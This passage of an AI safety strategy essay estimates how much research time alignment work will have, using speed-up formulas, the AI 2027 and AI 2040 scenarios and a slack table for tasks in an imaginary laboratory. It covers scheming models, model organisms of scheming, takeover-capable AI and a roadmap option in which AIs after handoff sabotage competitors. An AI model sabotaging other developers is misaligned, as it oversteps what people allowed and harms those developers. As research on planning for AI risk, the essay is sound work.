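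Some alignment plans depend on far larger speed-ups. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers use an early AI researcher to compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one calendar year. This requires an s above 100, which under the formula leaves people less than one day of the original 100-day project, even if the AI does everything else instantly. The plan therefore requires people to hand over nearly all the judgement as well as the labour. A commenter on the plan expects speed-ups to vary a lot between projects. The commenter thinks work limited mainly by labour, such as building evaluations, could go massively faster, while work limited by computing power would gain much less.

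Giving safety researchers more computing power helps, but with diminishing returns. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) contains a scenario in which a company normally spends 5% of its compute on safety research. Half of its safety learning continues whatever the compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the company moved all its compute into safety research, the share would be 20 times larger, but learning would go only

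0.5 + 0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.7

times as fast. If it sent all its compute to customers, learning would continue at half speed. One calendar month could thus be worth anything from half a month to 2.7 months of ordinary safety research. These numbers follow from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are not estimates.

### When capability research speeds up too

AI also shortens the window by speeding up capability research. Let P be the distance from the milestone to the deadline, expressed as the years of capability progress at today's pace that separate them. If capability research runs g times faster than today, the window in calendar time is

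W = P/g.

Alignment research runs s times faster during that window, so effective research time is

E = s × W = P × s/g.

The table applies this to a milestone and a deadline separated by five years of capability progress. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Capability speed-up g | Alignment speed-up s | Window in calendar time | Effective research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 5 years |
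| 10 | 10 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10 | 3 | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |

When s equals g, alignment and capability research speed up by the same factor, so the acceleration doesn't change effective research time. A tenfold acceleration leaves a tenth of the calendar time, but each month produces ten times as much alignment research. Researchers lose effective time only to the extent that their work speeds up less than capability research does.

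The result assumes that both speed-ups are constant and measured relative to today. It also assumes that the deadline comes at a fixed level of capability, so improving the world's defences can't delay it, and that alignment progress counts equally whether it comes from studying weak models or strong ones. The calculation ignores any step that takes a fixed amount of calendar time, an important omission discussed below.

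A value of 10 for g is plausible but may be too high. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that software progress might become ten times faster once AI can fully automate AI R&D, although expensive experiments or the need to retrain models from scratch might prevent this. It also offers a guess that software has been behind about half of recent progress. If the other half continued at its old pace, g would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, and the five-year distance would take about eleven calendar months instead of six. In the 2026 podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel considers six years of AI progress, as much as from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos, happening within one calendar year of human-level AI, which would make g 6 for that year. Alignment researchers would get six effective years if their work also went six times faster, but two if it went only twice as fast.

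Opinions also differ about s. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will reach a tenfold speed-up before most areas of safety research do. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* says that its author used to expect speed-ups of two to three times but now thinks relatively safe AIs could bring tenfold ones. In the table, that change adds about three and a half effective years.

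In reality both speed-ups will change during the window. The general formula is

E = ∫ (s/g) dp, from 0 to P,

where p counts years of capability progress at today's pace. Each stretch of capability progress contributes according to the ratio of the two speed-ups at that point. Suppose s and g are both 5 for the first two and a half years of progress. That stretch takes six calendar months and gives researchers two and a half effective years. If g then rises to 20 while s stays at 5, the second stretch takes only six calendar weeks and gives them seven and a half effective months. They would have the least time with the most capable models, where they may need it most.

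A change of this size in g is not extreme. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, capability research becomes 28 times faster over the assumed 18 calendar months between the automated coder and AI that surpasses top human experts. A factor of ten comes from the better models that do the research. The rest comes from compute, which doubles every six months and so grows eightfold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, assumes that the pace rises with the square root of research compute. Under that assumption, eight times the compute multiplies the pace by about 2.8, which combines with the tenfold gain from better models to give 28.

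*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) accounts for the changing pace with a "research clock", which counts accumulated research capacity instead of months. This is similar to effective research time, applied to capabilities. If a regulator halves the compute that goes into capability research, the pace at any given capability and total compute falls to √½, or 71%, of what it was. This adds 4.1 calendar months to the 18. The slower pace alone would stretch the 18 months to about 25, but total compute keeps growing during the extra months, so the research clock reaches the required total sooner.

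### The cost of staying safe

The ratio of the speed-ups also affects how much a developer has to invest in safety to stay safe, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on the long-term future, calls the safety tax. With most technologies, the tax doesn't depend on what the technology can do for research, but AI will eventually do most of the work on both capabilities and safety. The tax rises if AI becomes good at capability research first and falls if it becomes good at safety research first.

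Suppose a laboratory stays safe by spending 10% of its research budget on safety, which buys one unit of safety research for every nine units of capability research. AI then makes each dollar of capability research ten times as productive and each dollar of safety research three times as productive. To restore the old ratio, the laboratory has to spend 10/3 times as much on safety per dollar of capability research, which raises safety's share of the budget to 27%. Diminishing returns to safety spending would raise that share further.

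Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax will peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Before then, AI has fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, and people set the pace at which its abilities in different fields advance, so none can get far ahead of the others. Long after, AI will probably be good at every kind of research, and much of the general theory of alignment will exist. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields of research but not in others. He expects capability research to be among the first fields where it is superhuman, partly because success there is easier to measure, and partly because good safety research may need a kind of philosophical competence. He admits that uneven automation could favour safety instead. AI might also help companies and governments coordinate, which would make a high tax easier to bear if the help came before the peak.

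### One month in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario shows how much calendar time, subjective time and effective research time can differ. In October 2027 of the scenario, the leading company runs 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 57 times faster than a human. A reader calculated how much research this amounts to in a month, and a co-author replied with a much lower figure.

| What is counted, 1 to 31 October 2027 | Calculation | Result |
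|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | | 1 month |
| Subjective time of each copy | 57 / 12 | 4.75 years |
| Person-years of all copies together | 330,000 × 57 / 12 | 1.57 million |
| Years for a team of 100, if extra copies lose nothing | 3,300 × 57 / 12 | about 15,700 |
| Years for a team of 100, with a heavy loss | 50 × 57 / 12 | about 240 |
| Computing power | | 1 month's supply |

The reader rounded the third figure to 1.6 million person-years and asked what all that labour could be for. The author replied that it depends on how much researchers lose by working in parallel. With 3,300 copies for every member of a team of 100, the copies might achieve as much as 100 researchers working 3,300 times as fast, or they might only match 100 researchers working 50 times as fast. In the second case, the month is worth roughly 240 years of the team's work, which the author rounded up to 250. The author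 also gave 25,000 years as the upper end for October, but the stated numbers yield only about 15,700.

The choice of 50 is close to what a square-root rule would give, in which output grows with the square root of the number of workers, since √3,300 is about 57. This rule greatly affects whether the month is enough for a hard problem. In debates about AI-assisted safety research, one participant has raised the possibility that avoiding catastrophe will take what the 300 best safety researchers would achieve in 500 years. That is 150,000 person-years, less than a tenth of the October total. Under the square-root rule, however, the copies would do only about 160 of the 500 years of that team's work in the month, even if all of them worked on alignment.

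Most of the AIs in the scenario are trying to invent superintelligence. If 1% of them worked on alignment, they would still put in 15,700 person-years. Each would also still have 4.75 subjective years, because the size of the group doesn't affect how long a chain of thought any one AI can complete.

Computing power for experiments doesn't increase with the copies' thinking speed either. The company allocates it separately from the power that runs the copies, and they get one month's supply. A training run that takes two calendar weeks lasts more than two years in their subjective time. If each run depends on the result of the previous one, only about two fit into the month.

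### How much of the work is serial

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that serial work will hold alignment back. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are divided into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are divided into four 25-year pieces, which adding people cannot shorten. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-level abilities across the board, is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that brings AGI two years closer would be fatal, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares therefore objects to safety research that also advances capabilities, even when it seems to help safety more.

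The numbers are invented, but Soares has historical reasons for believing that some of the research is long and serial. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without a researcher who withdrew for years to rethink the basic concepts. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing them may take a new generation, trained enough to understand the problem and young enough to see it afresh. If alignment needs three such replacements, five calendar years after the first dangerously capable AI won't be enough, however many researchers join. Soares accepts that some alignment work is easy to divide, such as observing how existing models behave, because many people could study the same AI at once.

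One critic pointed out that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas countries at war have sped up engineering enormously. A defender answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Once somebody does, many engineers could help with the rest. Another critic doubted that people need a complete theory, since a practical craft might be enough to align AIs of about human ability, and those AIs could then improve the craft before more capable ones arrive. This would avoid the long pieces of serial research, but only if the craft stays ahead of the AIs' abilities at every step.

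AIs that think faster weaken the argument more than either reply does. Extra researchers can't shorten a serial piece of work, but a faster researcher can. In the laboratory's window of six calendar months, an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human has 25 subjective years, exactly the length of one of Soares's pieces. That leaves no spare time, and the AI must be able to do every step by thinking. If a tenth of the piece has to wait for people or experiments, that tenth takes two and a half calendar years, and the whole piece takes almost three.

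It is unclear how much of alignment is like that tenth. The researcher David Demitri Africa gives the discouraging example of Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides of a question before a judge. Progress has been slow despite very strong teams and access to automation. The researchers hit obstacles that were hard to foresee, such as AI juries whose members judged too similarly. When people discover obstacles only by running into them, they have to work through them in sequence, no faster than the experiments allow. The change of generations that Soares describes may not get much faster either. Copies of one model probably share its mistaken concepts, and training a successor that might not share them takes calendar time.

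### Why calendar time still matters

Alignment researchers also depend on people who don't think any faster. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that research needs calendar time in its own right, and that a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee enough of it. If takeoff lasts N years and safety research needs N + 1, the result is bad however large N is. He also argues that finding the principles of safe AI isn't enough, because everyone with a supercomputer has to understand and apply them. The theories of evolution and plate tectonics took decades to become generally accepted. People had to refine the arguments, collect evidence and write good textbooks, and some opponents never changed their minds and had to be replaced by the next generation.

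One person raised bias in machine learning as an apparent counterexample, since experts came to treat it as a serious issue within about five years. Byrnes agrees that not every idea takes decades, and that mathematicians may accept a new proof within months. But fighting bias was a popular cause in universities and technology companies from the start, and the field still lacks settled methods. He wants AI safety to become like bridge safety, with established practices that everyone follows and the law requires. The person replied that research on bias is stuck on unsolved philosophical problems, but that five years had been enough for its scholars to gain positions throughout a presidential administration.

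Both sides have a point, because researchers can influence policy well before they agree on methods. AI could also speed up parts of Byrnes's list, such as collecting evidence and writing textbooks. And if only a handful of companies can train the most dangerous models, far fewer people need to be convinced than for evolution. Decades may therefore be too pessimistic, but persuasion, testing and legislation will probably still take at least months of calendar time.

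Such fixed delays are what the ratio result leaves out. With an implementation lag L in calendar time, the effective research time left for finding the idea is

E = s × (W − L).

If both speed-ups are 10 and the window lasts six calendar months, researchers have five effective years when there is no lag. A lag of three calendar months halves this to two and a half years, and the eight-month lag from the laboratory's schedule leaves them none. At today's pace, the same eight months would use up only a small part of a five-year window. Faster progress therefore leaves alignment researchers with less effective time, even when their own work speeds up just as much.

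Competition makes this worse. A commenter on *What’s the short timeline plan?* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out. If the leading developer could do 100 effective years of safety research per calendar year, a nine-week lead would give it about 17 effective years. It would still have only nine calendar weeks to persuade its competitor to use the results, or to prepare a defence if the competitor refuses.

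### Greenblatt's six effective years

*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, that allows for delays of this kind. Safety researchers might "quite optimistically" have one calendar year with AIs that speed up work threefold and another with AIs that speed it up tenfold. They might lose half of the benefit to integration delays, safety taxes and the difficulty of accelerating safety work in particular, which he estimates would leave "6 additional effective years". Coordinal Research, which develops tools for automating safety research, cites his warning about integration delays as a reason to build such tools early.

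The sum works if the benefit means the gain over what people would have achieved anyway. Without AI, two calendar years bring two effective years. The AIs add 3 − 1 = 2 effective years in the first year and 10 − 1 = 9 in the second. Half of the combined 11 is 5.5, or about six. Researchers then get 2 + 5.5 = 7.5 effective years, an average alignment speed-up of 3.75. Halving the whole output instead gives (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, which is also close to six, but only 4.5 of those years would be additional.

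Nine of the 11 years come from the second calendar year, so the estimate depends heavily on the developer having that full year. If the same AIs speed up capability research tenfold, the second year contains ten years of capability progress at the old pace. Unless the deadline is at least that much progress away, the developer would have to deliberately slow capability research to get the full year. If a takeover-capable AI arrived after only three months with the 10× AIs, they would add 2.25 effective years instead of 9. With half of the benefit lost, as before, the total gain would be about two effective years instead of six.

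## Why each task has its own interval

Six effective years of research could be more than enough for one safety task and almost useless for another. A company that wants to stop anyone from stealing its models has to order hardware, rebuild its networks and vet its staff, and extra research won't make the hardware arrive sooner. Developing a theory of how AIs acquire their goals doesn't involve waiting for hardware, so fast-thinking AIs could speed it up a great deal. Researchers therefore need to specify the task when they estimate the time available.

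### The argument against a single number

The argument has three premises:

1. Tasks become workable at different capability milestones. A company can start protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without any help from AI. Researchers can't study a scheming model until some model schemes.
2. Tasks fall due at different deadlines. Model weights need protection as soon as they are worth stealing, which is probably well before any AI can take over. Nobody needs a way to align superintelligence until someone is about to build it.
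3. Tasks run on different clocks. Governments negotiate in calendar time, while an AI working on a proof uses its own subjective time. For the progress of a whole research field, the best measure is effective research time.

If these premises are true, a figure such as "eighteen months" has the right start and end points for only a few tasks, and for some of those, calendar time is the wrong measure.

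The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third would fail if AI sped up everything equally. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why that won't happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine that all the changes from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If people had also thought and acted ten times faster, history would have taken the same course. But human beings are hard to speed up, so they would have lived through those changes as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day during the real century.

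People can't know which task will finish last without estimating an interval for each and comparing them. If they did know, a single number would still be enough. For example, if aligning the first takeover-capable AI took so long that every other task had time to spare, only the interval for that task would matter.

The better question is therefore: for task T, how much time of kind K lies between milestone M and deadline D, and how much does T need? If A is the time available and N is the time needed, both measured on clock K, the slack S is

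S = A − N.

A task with positive slack can finish in time, and one with negative slack will be late unless something changes. Some tasks need enough of two kinds of time, such as two effective years of research followed by four calendar months of installation.

Whole brain emulation is an example of negative slack. It would copy human brains into software, so that human minds could work at the speed of AI and people wouldn't have to trust AI with work they can't check. The AI 2040 roadmap includes one author's guess, made with very low confidence, that this would take three to five calendar years after fairly powerful AIs arrive, even with enormous funding. If the company in the roadmap has only its lead of one to twelve months, the slack is between minus two years and almost minus five.

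The same lead could be more than enough for another task. After a handoff, the AIs in charge have to keep their successors safe and deal with dangers from outside the company, such as a competitor's misaligned AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* guesses that, if the handoff went well, they would have a better than 90% chance of success with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. A twelve-month lead would then leave them eleven months of slack.

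### How to split up the work

People could always split safety research into smaller tasks, but a split is useful here only if the parts start at different milestones, have different deadlines or run on different timescales. Six properties of the work usually determine whether they do.

How soon work on a task can start depends mostly on whether it needs access to advanced systems. Studying scheming, for example, involves at least two tasks with different milestones. The roadmap plans to study scheming through imperfect stand-ins, which it calls misalignment analogies. It guesses, with low confidence, that half of the value of this research will come from models that scheme without anyone having directly trained them to. Such models are hard to get because they have to be capable enough to scheme and researchers then have to catch them. Another sixth of the value would come from models trained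 to behave like schemers, and the remaining third from models that resemble a schemer only in some abstract way, such as one that expresses conservative political views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. Researchers can build this last kind of model long before any AI can scheme.

A task's serial depth, meaning how much of its work must be done in sequence, determines whether it benefits from more researchers or only from faster ones. Redwood Research thinks AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than humans. At 30 times human speed, an AI could do ten years of uninterrupted thinking in four months. Four two-month experiments run one after another would add eight months, so it helps to estimate the thinking and the experiments separately.

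People can use more AI labour on tasks whose results are easier to check. For example, AIs could help design equipment that verifies whether countries are keeping an agreement, and people could test each design by having one team try to cheat it while another defends it. Alignment research often has no such test. The roadmap expresses a worry that AIs are good at producing philosophy that looks valid but isn't. This weakness may also delay minimum handoff capability. One of its authors gives an 80% confidence interval of 5 to 100 times for how much AI will be speeding up AI R&D when that capability is reached. If capability progress speeds up by the same factor, progress that would take five years at today's pace would take between 18 days and one year.

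Tasks also differ in how much computing power they need. Redwood Research expects work on making AIs fit for handoff to gain more from extra labour, relative to extra computing power, than capability research does. This would help safety work as AI labour becomes plentiful, but only in the parts that aren't held up by experiments.

Institutional delays add time that more labour or computing power can't remove. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced the results of its final trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Even if an AI had analysed the trial data in one afternoon, the agency would still have had to give 15 days' notice. An AI safety standard that needs official approval could face a similar delay.

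Finally, a task may depend on other tasks. The roadmap's authors suggest that people who want AIs to work on whole brain emulation might first make sure that those AIs aren't scheming. In such a case the second task can't start when the AIs become capable enough, but only when the first task is finished. If task T has milestone M and depends on task U, which finishes on date F, then

start of T = the later of M and F.

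A delay in U therefore shortens the time for T even if AI progress stays exactly on schedule.

### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several "grand challenges" besides alignment, including new weapons, extreme concentration of power, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They reject the all-or-nothing view that people either fail at alignment and lose everything, or succeed and let AI solve the rest. Many problems will be easier with superintelligent help, which is a reason to postpone work on them. The two therefore ask which of these challenges people can leave to an aligned superintelligence.

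Some challenges need a solution before AI reaches the relevant capability milestone. For example, if new weapons become available before an aligned superintelligence does, the superintelligence can't help prevent their first use.

Other challenges come later, but the opportunity to deal with them closes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of resources in the Solar System. Russia increased its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and its size still makes it powerful. Similarly, a country or company with a temporary lead in space technology could claim resources that make it permanently dominant. Other countries are more likely to stop this if a law already forbids it and they are still strong enough to enforce that law, so they need to agree on it long before anyone mines asteroids on a large scale.

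Precedents and time lags are further reasons not to wait. Early decisions about how to treat digital minds could set lasting precedents, even if people made them in ignorance. Institutions can also be slow to change, so a government that wants to use advanced AI in a crisis may have to remove its own bureaucratic obstacles years in advance.

Another criterion is what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. People find it easier to agree on fair rules when they don't know who will benefit from them. Companies and countries might accept a plan for sharing power while each still thinks a rival could win the race to superintelligence. Once the winner is known, it has much less reason to agree.

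Work can also be urgent because it might bring superintelligent assistance sooner, improve it or give more people access to it. For example, if people learn to recognise good reasoning in areas where nobody can check the answer, later AIs could be more useful for every other problem.

These criteria fit the slack formula. People can leave a task to an aligned superintelligence if the interval between its arrival and the task's deadline is longer than the task will then take, including any institutional lag. Aligning the first superintelligence fails this condition by definition, since no aligned superintelligence exists yet to help. People could still leave much of that work to weaker AIs they already trust.

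Some AI strategy researchers want to postpone much more. They expect AI to make humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundred times greater than today, perhaps in about five years, though they give a range of 1.5 to 15. Today's work on questions that matter only after that point might then add very little, so they would postpone most research on space governance, laws for superintelligence and even the alignment of superintelligence. But they think research can't wait if it informs a decision people must make before then. One urgent question is which checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government, because people have to find and repair these in advance. Another is how to make early AIs help researchers instead of overwhelming them with convincing nonsense.

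A critic of this approach pointed out how much depends on the probability that the extra research will arrive in time. Let p be the chance that AI does at least a hundred times as much work on a question before people need the answer. If work done now would be worth V without that help, and at most a hundredth of V with it, its expected value is at most

(1 − p) × V + p × V/100.

When p is 50%, this is about half of V, so a late question is still the better choice if it is more than twice as important as an early one. When p is 90%, it is about a ninth of V. If the value of extra work falls in proportion to the work already done, a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get about half as much effort as an equally important one that can't wait. A question with a 90% chance should get about a tenth as much.

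The critic doubted that p is above 90% for many questions. AIs might be good at engineering but bad at this kind of reasoning, outside researchers might not have access to them, or people might need the answer early to spread the idea. A defender replied that some questions are safe to postpone. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon. Both recommend doing some work on late questions now and differ mainly about how much.

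The case for waiting is strongest for strategy because strategy work is almost entirely thinking. A system that monitors air and sewage for new diseases also needs factories, equipment and trained staff, so postponing it would be unsafe even if p were 100% for the thinking. People may also have to work on a question for a while before they can recognise a good answer, much as a manager finds it easier to hire for a job she has done herself.

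### The four phases of the AI 2040 roadmap

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario of what its authors think people should do, in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The alignment roadmap published with it covers the case in which no such delay is possible. Its authors call the roadmap a very rough draft and think that an AI takeover may be the most likely outcome even for a company that follows it. They divide the company's work into four phases, separated by levels of capability rather than dates.

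The first phase is preparation, which lasts until initial transformative AI, the level at which AI speeds up AI research labour about threefold. Researchers use this phase to build the tests and experimental set-ups they will need for more capable models. The authors think that building these could be most of the difficulty of the research that uses them. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives a compatible list for an imaginary AI developer called Magma, which should raise awareness of the risks, get ready to obtain safety research from AIs and prepare for extreme security before AI speeds up its R&D more than threefold. If Anthropic has already reached this level, as the evidence from late 2026 suggests, any preparation it has not finished is late.

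The second phase, mitigation and elicitation, lasts until the company pauses to use its lead for safety. Elicitation means getting an AI to work as well as it can. In this phase, AIs help create and study models that resemble schemers, improve security and build tests of whether a handoff would go well. Researchers also try to improve the AIs' judgement on questions whose answers nobody can quickly check. They might remove an idea from an AI's training data and see whether the AI can rediscover it, or have an AI design a rocket without any tests and see whether it works. They hope that good reasoning in such areas will carry over to alignment. This training could also make AIs more capable in general, so the authors want people to pursue it only with care.

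During this phase the company also tries to gain lead time, for instance by helping governments find secret AI projects and verify agreements. According to the paper, AI might not become very useful for many such efforts until it is well above the level of initial transformative AI. Tasks in the same phase can therefore have different milestones, and someone who measures every interval from the start of the phase will overestimate the time available for some tasks.

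The third phase, the pause, lasts by default from minimum handoff capability until the handoff. The company stops increasing the general capability of its AIs, makes sure they are trustworthy, and improves any narrow skills they still lack for safety work. The company should use most of its lead for this but leave some for the AIs that take over.

In the final phase, after the handoff, the AIs have to make each generation of successors at least as trustworthy as the last. They must also stay ahead of less careful competitors or stop them. If their alignment method requires few resources, they can give it to the competitors, who have a good reason to use it. If it requires many, competitors in a race will probably refuse it, and the AIs would have to outrun them, obtain regulation that binds them, or sabotage them. These options would take different amounts of time, so calculating the time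 needed after handoff requires knowing how the company intends to deal with its competitors.

The phases are useful for deciding what to work on next, but the length of a phase is not the time researchers have to solve a problem. Security work, for example, starts in the first phase and has to continue through all the others. Even the handoff may not happen on a single date. Redwood Research suggests that people could trust AIs with some tasks earlier than others. If the AIs were ready for everything except strategic decisions, humans could keep making those until a later generation of AIs was ready. This would only work for a while, because human decisions could soon become too slow for the company to stay competitive.

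An earlier piece, *The Checklist* by Sam Bowman of Anthropic (2024), also divides AI development by the capabilities of the strongest models, into three chapters. The first is preparation for transformative AI, which Bowman defines roughly as AI that could replace a human in any job that can be done remotely, including AI R&D. In the second, AI greatly speeds up safety research. People have to solve the core problems of alignment before this chapter ends, or reach some almost equally difficult goal that also rules out a catastrophic loss of control. In the third, models are broadly superhuman, and Bowman thinks people would be unlikely to recover from major errors.

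Both plans use AI labour to finish work that people can't finish alone. The roadmap adds a definite pause and a handoff to AIs, whereas Bowman expects governments and other large organisations to be heavily involved by the third chapter. A reviewer of the checklist couldn't judge whether the earlier steps would lead to this end state because it was too unclear.

The same reviewer argued that Bowman set the deadline for the strongest security too late. Bowman wanted early transformative AI to be secure against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, with stronger protection only for broadly superhuman models. The reviewer replied that an AI that makes software research on AI more than five times as productive would already be one of the most valuable things a state could steal, so the strongest protection is due at that point, a chapter earlier. They agreed that security was necessary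 but disagreed about which milestone makes each level of it urgent. An estimate of the total time until superintelligence would not have revealed this disagreement.

### Six tasks in the imaginary laboratory

The table below applies the slack formula to the imaginary laboratory, using the same dates as before and invented figures for the time each task needs. Only one figure, in the last row, has a source. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for preparing the technology needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China, and the table uses the midpoint of 18 months.

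| Task | Milestone | Deadline | Clock | Available | Needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Initial transformative AI, 1 July 2026 | Automated coder, 1 January 2027 | Calendar time | 6 months | 9 months | −3 months |
| Detecting deception in the first AI researchers | Initial transformative AI, 1 July 2026 | First use of AI researchers, 1 July 2027 | Effective research time | 12 months | 10 months | +2 months |
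| Checking AI-written alignment research | Full AI R&D automation, 1 July 2027 | Handoff, 1 April 2028 | Subjective time of human reviewers | 9 months | 8 months | +1 month |
| Preparing handoff | Minimum handoff capability, 1 October 2027 | Handoff, 1 April 2028 | Effective research time | 4 years | 3.5 years | +6 months |
| Aligning superintelligence | Handoff, 1 April 2028 | Competitor's takeover-capable AI, 1 July 2028 | Effective research time | 10 years | 8 years | +2 years |
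| Verifying an international agreement | Initial transformative AI, 1 July 2026 | First takeover-capable AI, 1 January 2028 | Calendar time | 18 months | 24 months | −6 months |

The effective research times assume that alignment research speeds up by a factor of 3 for detecting deception, 8 for preparing handoff and 40 for aligning superintelligence. The test for deception also includes the eight-month implementation lag from the laboratory's earlier schedule, which leaves four of its twelve calendar months for finding the idea. At a speed-up of 3, those four months equal twelve effective months. The other two figures include no lag, because they optimistically assume that the laboratory can apply each result to its own models immediately.

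For human reviewers, subjective time is the same as calendar time, but the amount they have to read depends on how much the AIs write. If the AIs wrote twice as much research and the laboratory wanted to rely on all of it, the reviewers would need 16 months instead of 8. Faster AI can therefore make a task take longer as well as bring its deadline closer.

Securing the model weights is the first task to miss its deadline. The automated coder arrives on 1 January 2027, but the weights aren't secure until 1 April. For those three months, a thief could take a model that is already very useful for AI R&D, and the laboratory has to rely on nobody succeeding. The agreement misses its deadline by six calendar months, but that deadline comes a year later. The technology for the agreement takes 18 months, followed by six months of negotiation. If the technology took only one year, the agreement would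 be ready exactly on time, and if it took two, the agreement would be a year late.

Neither of these tasks had to wait for initial transformative AI. The laboratory could have started on security on 1 April 2026 and finished exactly on time. In this example, the milestone for both tasks is when people decided that AI was dangerous enough to justify acting. Their windows are therefore easier to lengthen than the window for preparing handoff, which needs an AI that doesn't exist until October 2027.

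Someone who used the single figure of 18 months, from initial transformative AI to the first takeover-capable AI, for every task would misjudge whether there is enough time for several of them. Security would appear to have nine months to spare when it is three months short. Aligning superintelligence needs eight years of research, so it would appear impossible to finish in time, although it has the most slack of any task in the table.

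Which task fails first depends on how long each one takes. If the laboratory could secure its weights in five months, security would have a month of slack and the agreement would fail first. If the test for deception took 13 effective months, it would fail first, on 1 July 2027. The margin is very small because two effective months of slack are only about 20 calendar days at a speed-up of 3.

### Interactions, indivisible problems and missing tasks

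The tasks affect one another, so reading the six rows separately can make the schedule look safer than it is. Suppose a competitor steals the automated coder while it is unprotected and uses it to reach takeover-capable AI three months earlier, on 1 April 2028. That is also the planned date of handoff, so the AIs would have no time left to align superintelligence. That task had the most slack, but it would now be eight effective years short, even though nothing about superintelligence itself had changed.

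The laboratory could instead hand off on 1 January 2028. This would restore the three months for aligning superintelligence but leave only three calendar months for preparing the handoff. At a speed-up of 8, those three months amount to two effective years, a year and a half less than the task needs. The human reviewers would also lose three months and end up two months short. Redwood Research expects real developers to face this trade-off between using their lead to make the handoff safer and saving it for the AIs afterwards. It also expects that developers will have to guess, because they probably won't know how much lead those AIs will need.

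These interactions are a serious objection to reading the table one row at a time, but using a single interval for all the tasks wouldn't solve the problem. The laboratory could work out the effects of the theft only because it had a start, an end and a clock for every task. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, from 15 pairs with six tasks to 190 with 20, so people would have to concentrate on the strongest links, such as those between security, a competitor's progress and the time left after handoff, and recalculate when one of the dates changes.

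Another objection is that the most important problem may not divide into separate tasks. Perhaps alignment requires a single deep understanding of how minds acquire goals, and every task on the list is either easy already or impossible until someone has it. In that case, a laboratory that had completed 19 of its 20 tasks could be no safer than one that had completed none. Redwood Research gives some support to this objection when it says that AIs in charge of safety research must be trustworthy on confusing, open-ended work that people can't check. This requirement applies to almost everything the AIs would do after handoff.

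If so, the hard core of alignment should be one long task with a single interval. The question for task T can be asked of a large task as well as a small one. The hard core would still differ from security or an international agreement in its milestone, its deadline and its clock. The other tasks would matter mostly because they could give people more time for it. Kokotajlo's view has this structure. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which he says that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and probably not in time. His proposed remedy is a different task, the agreement in *AI 2040*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an agreement that would ban runaway intelligence explosions and leave a cautious decade for alignment and other problems.

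The objection does rule out using the number of tasks on the list with positive slack as a measure of safety. If one essential task has negative slack, the others can't make up for it unless one of them delays that task's deadline or makes the task unnecessary.

The list may also omit something essential. *What's the short timeline plan?* says earlier lists, including Bowman's, are insufficient for what is at stake, though it acknowledges that their authors didn't intend them as extensive plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse include "unknown unknowns" among their grand challenges because an intelligence explosion would probably bring problems that nobody has thought of.

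A single number omits even more than an incomplete list, since it names no tasks, while a list at least lets critics say what is missing. They are more likely to notice a gap if they start from a possible failure and work backwards to what would have prevented it. If they start from existing research areas, they will mostly find tasks that someone is already working on. The reviewer of Bowman's checklist used the first approach when asking what final state the plan was meant to reach.

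Keeping some slack for unlisted tasks is also sensible. For example, the laboratory's table has no row for persuading managers to give the safety team the computing power it needs for the October 2027 model. If this takes two calendar months and no research can happen in that time, preparing handoff loses 16 effective months, which turns its slack of six effective months into a shortfall of ten.

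## Whether AI can do the alignment research in time

The laboratory in the example has three calendar months to align superintelligence. The work takes eight effective years, so AI has to make alignment research at least 32 times faster. The laboratory's test for deception requires a speed-up of at least 2.5 times, and its preparation for handoff requires a speed-up of at least 7 times. Such plans can work only if AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and if people can tell whether its results are correct.

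### Two feedback loops

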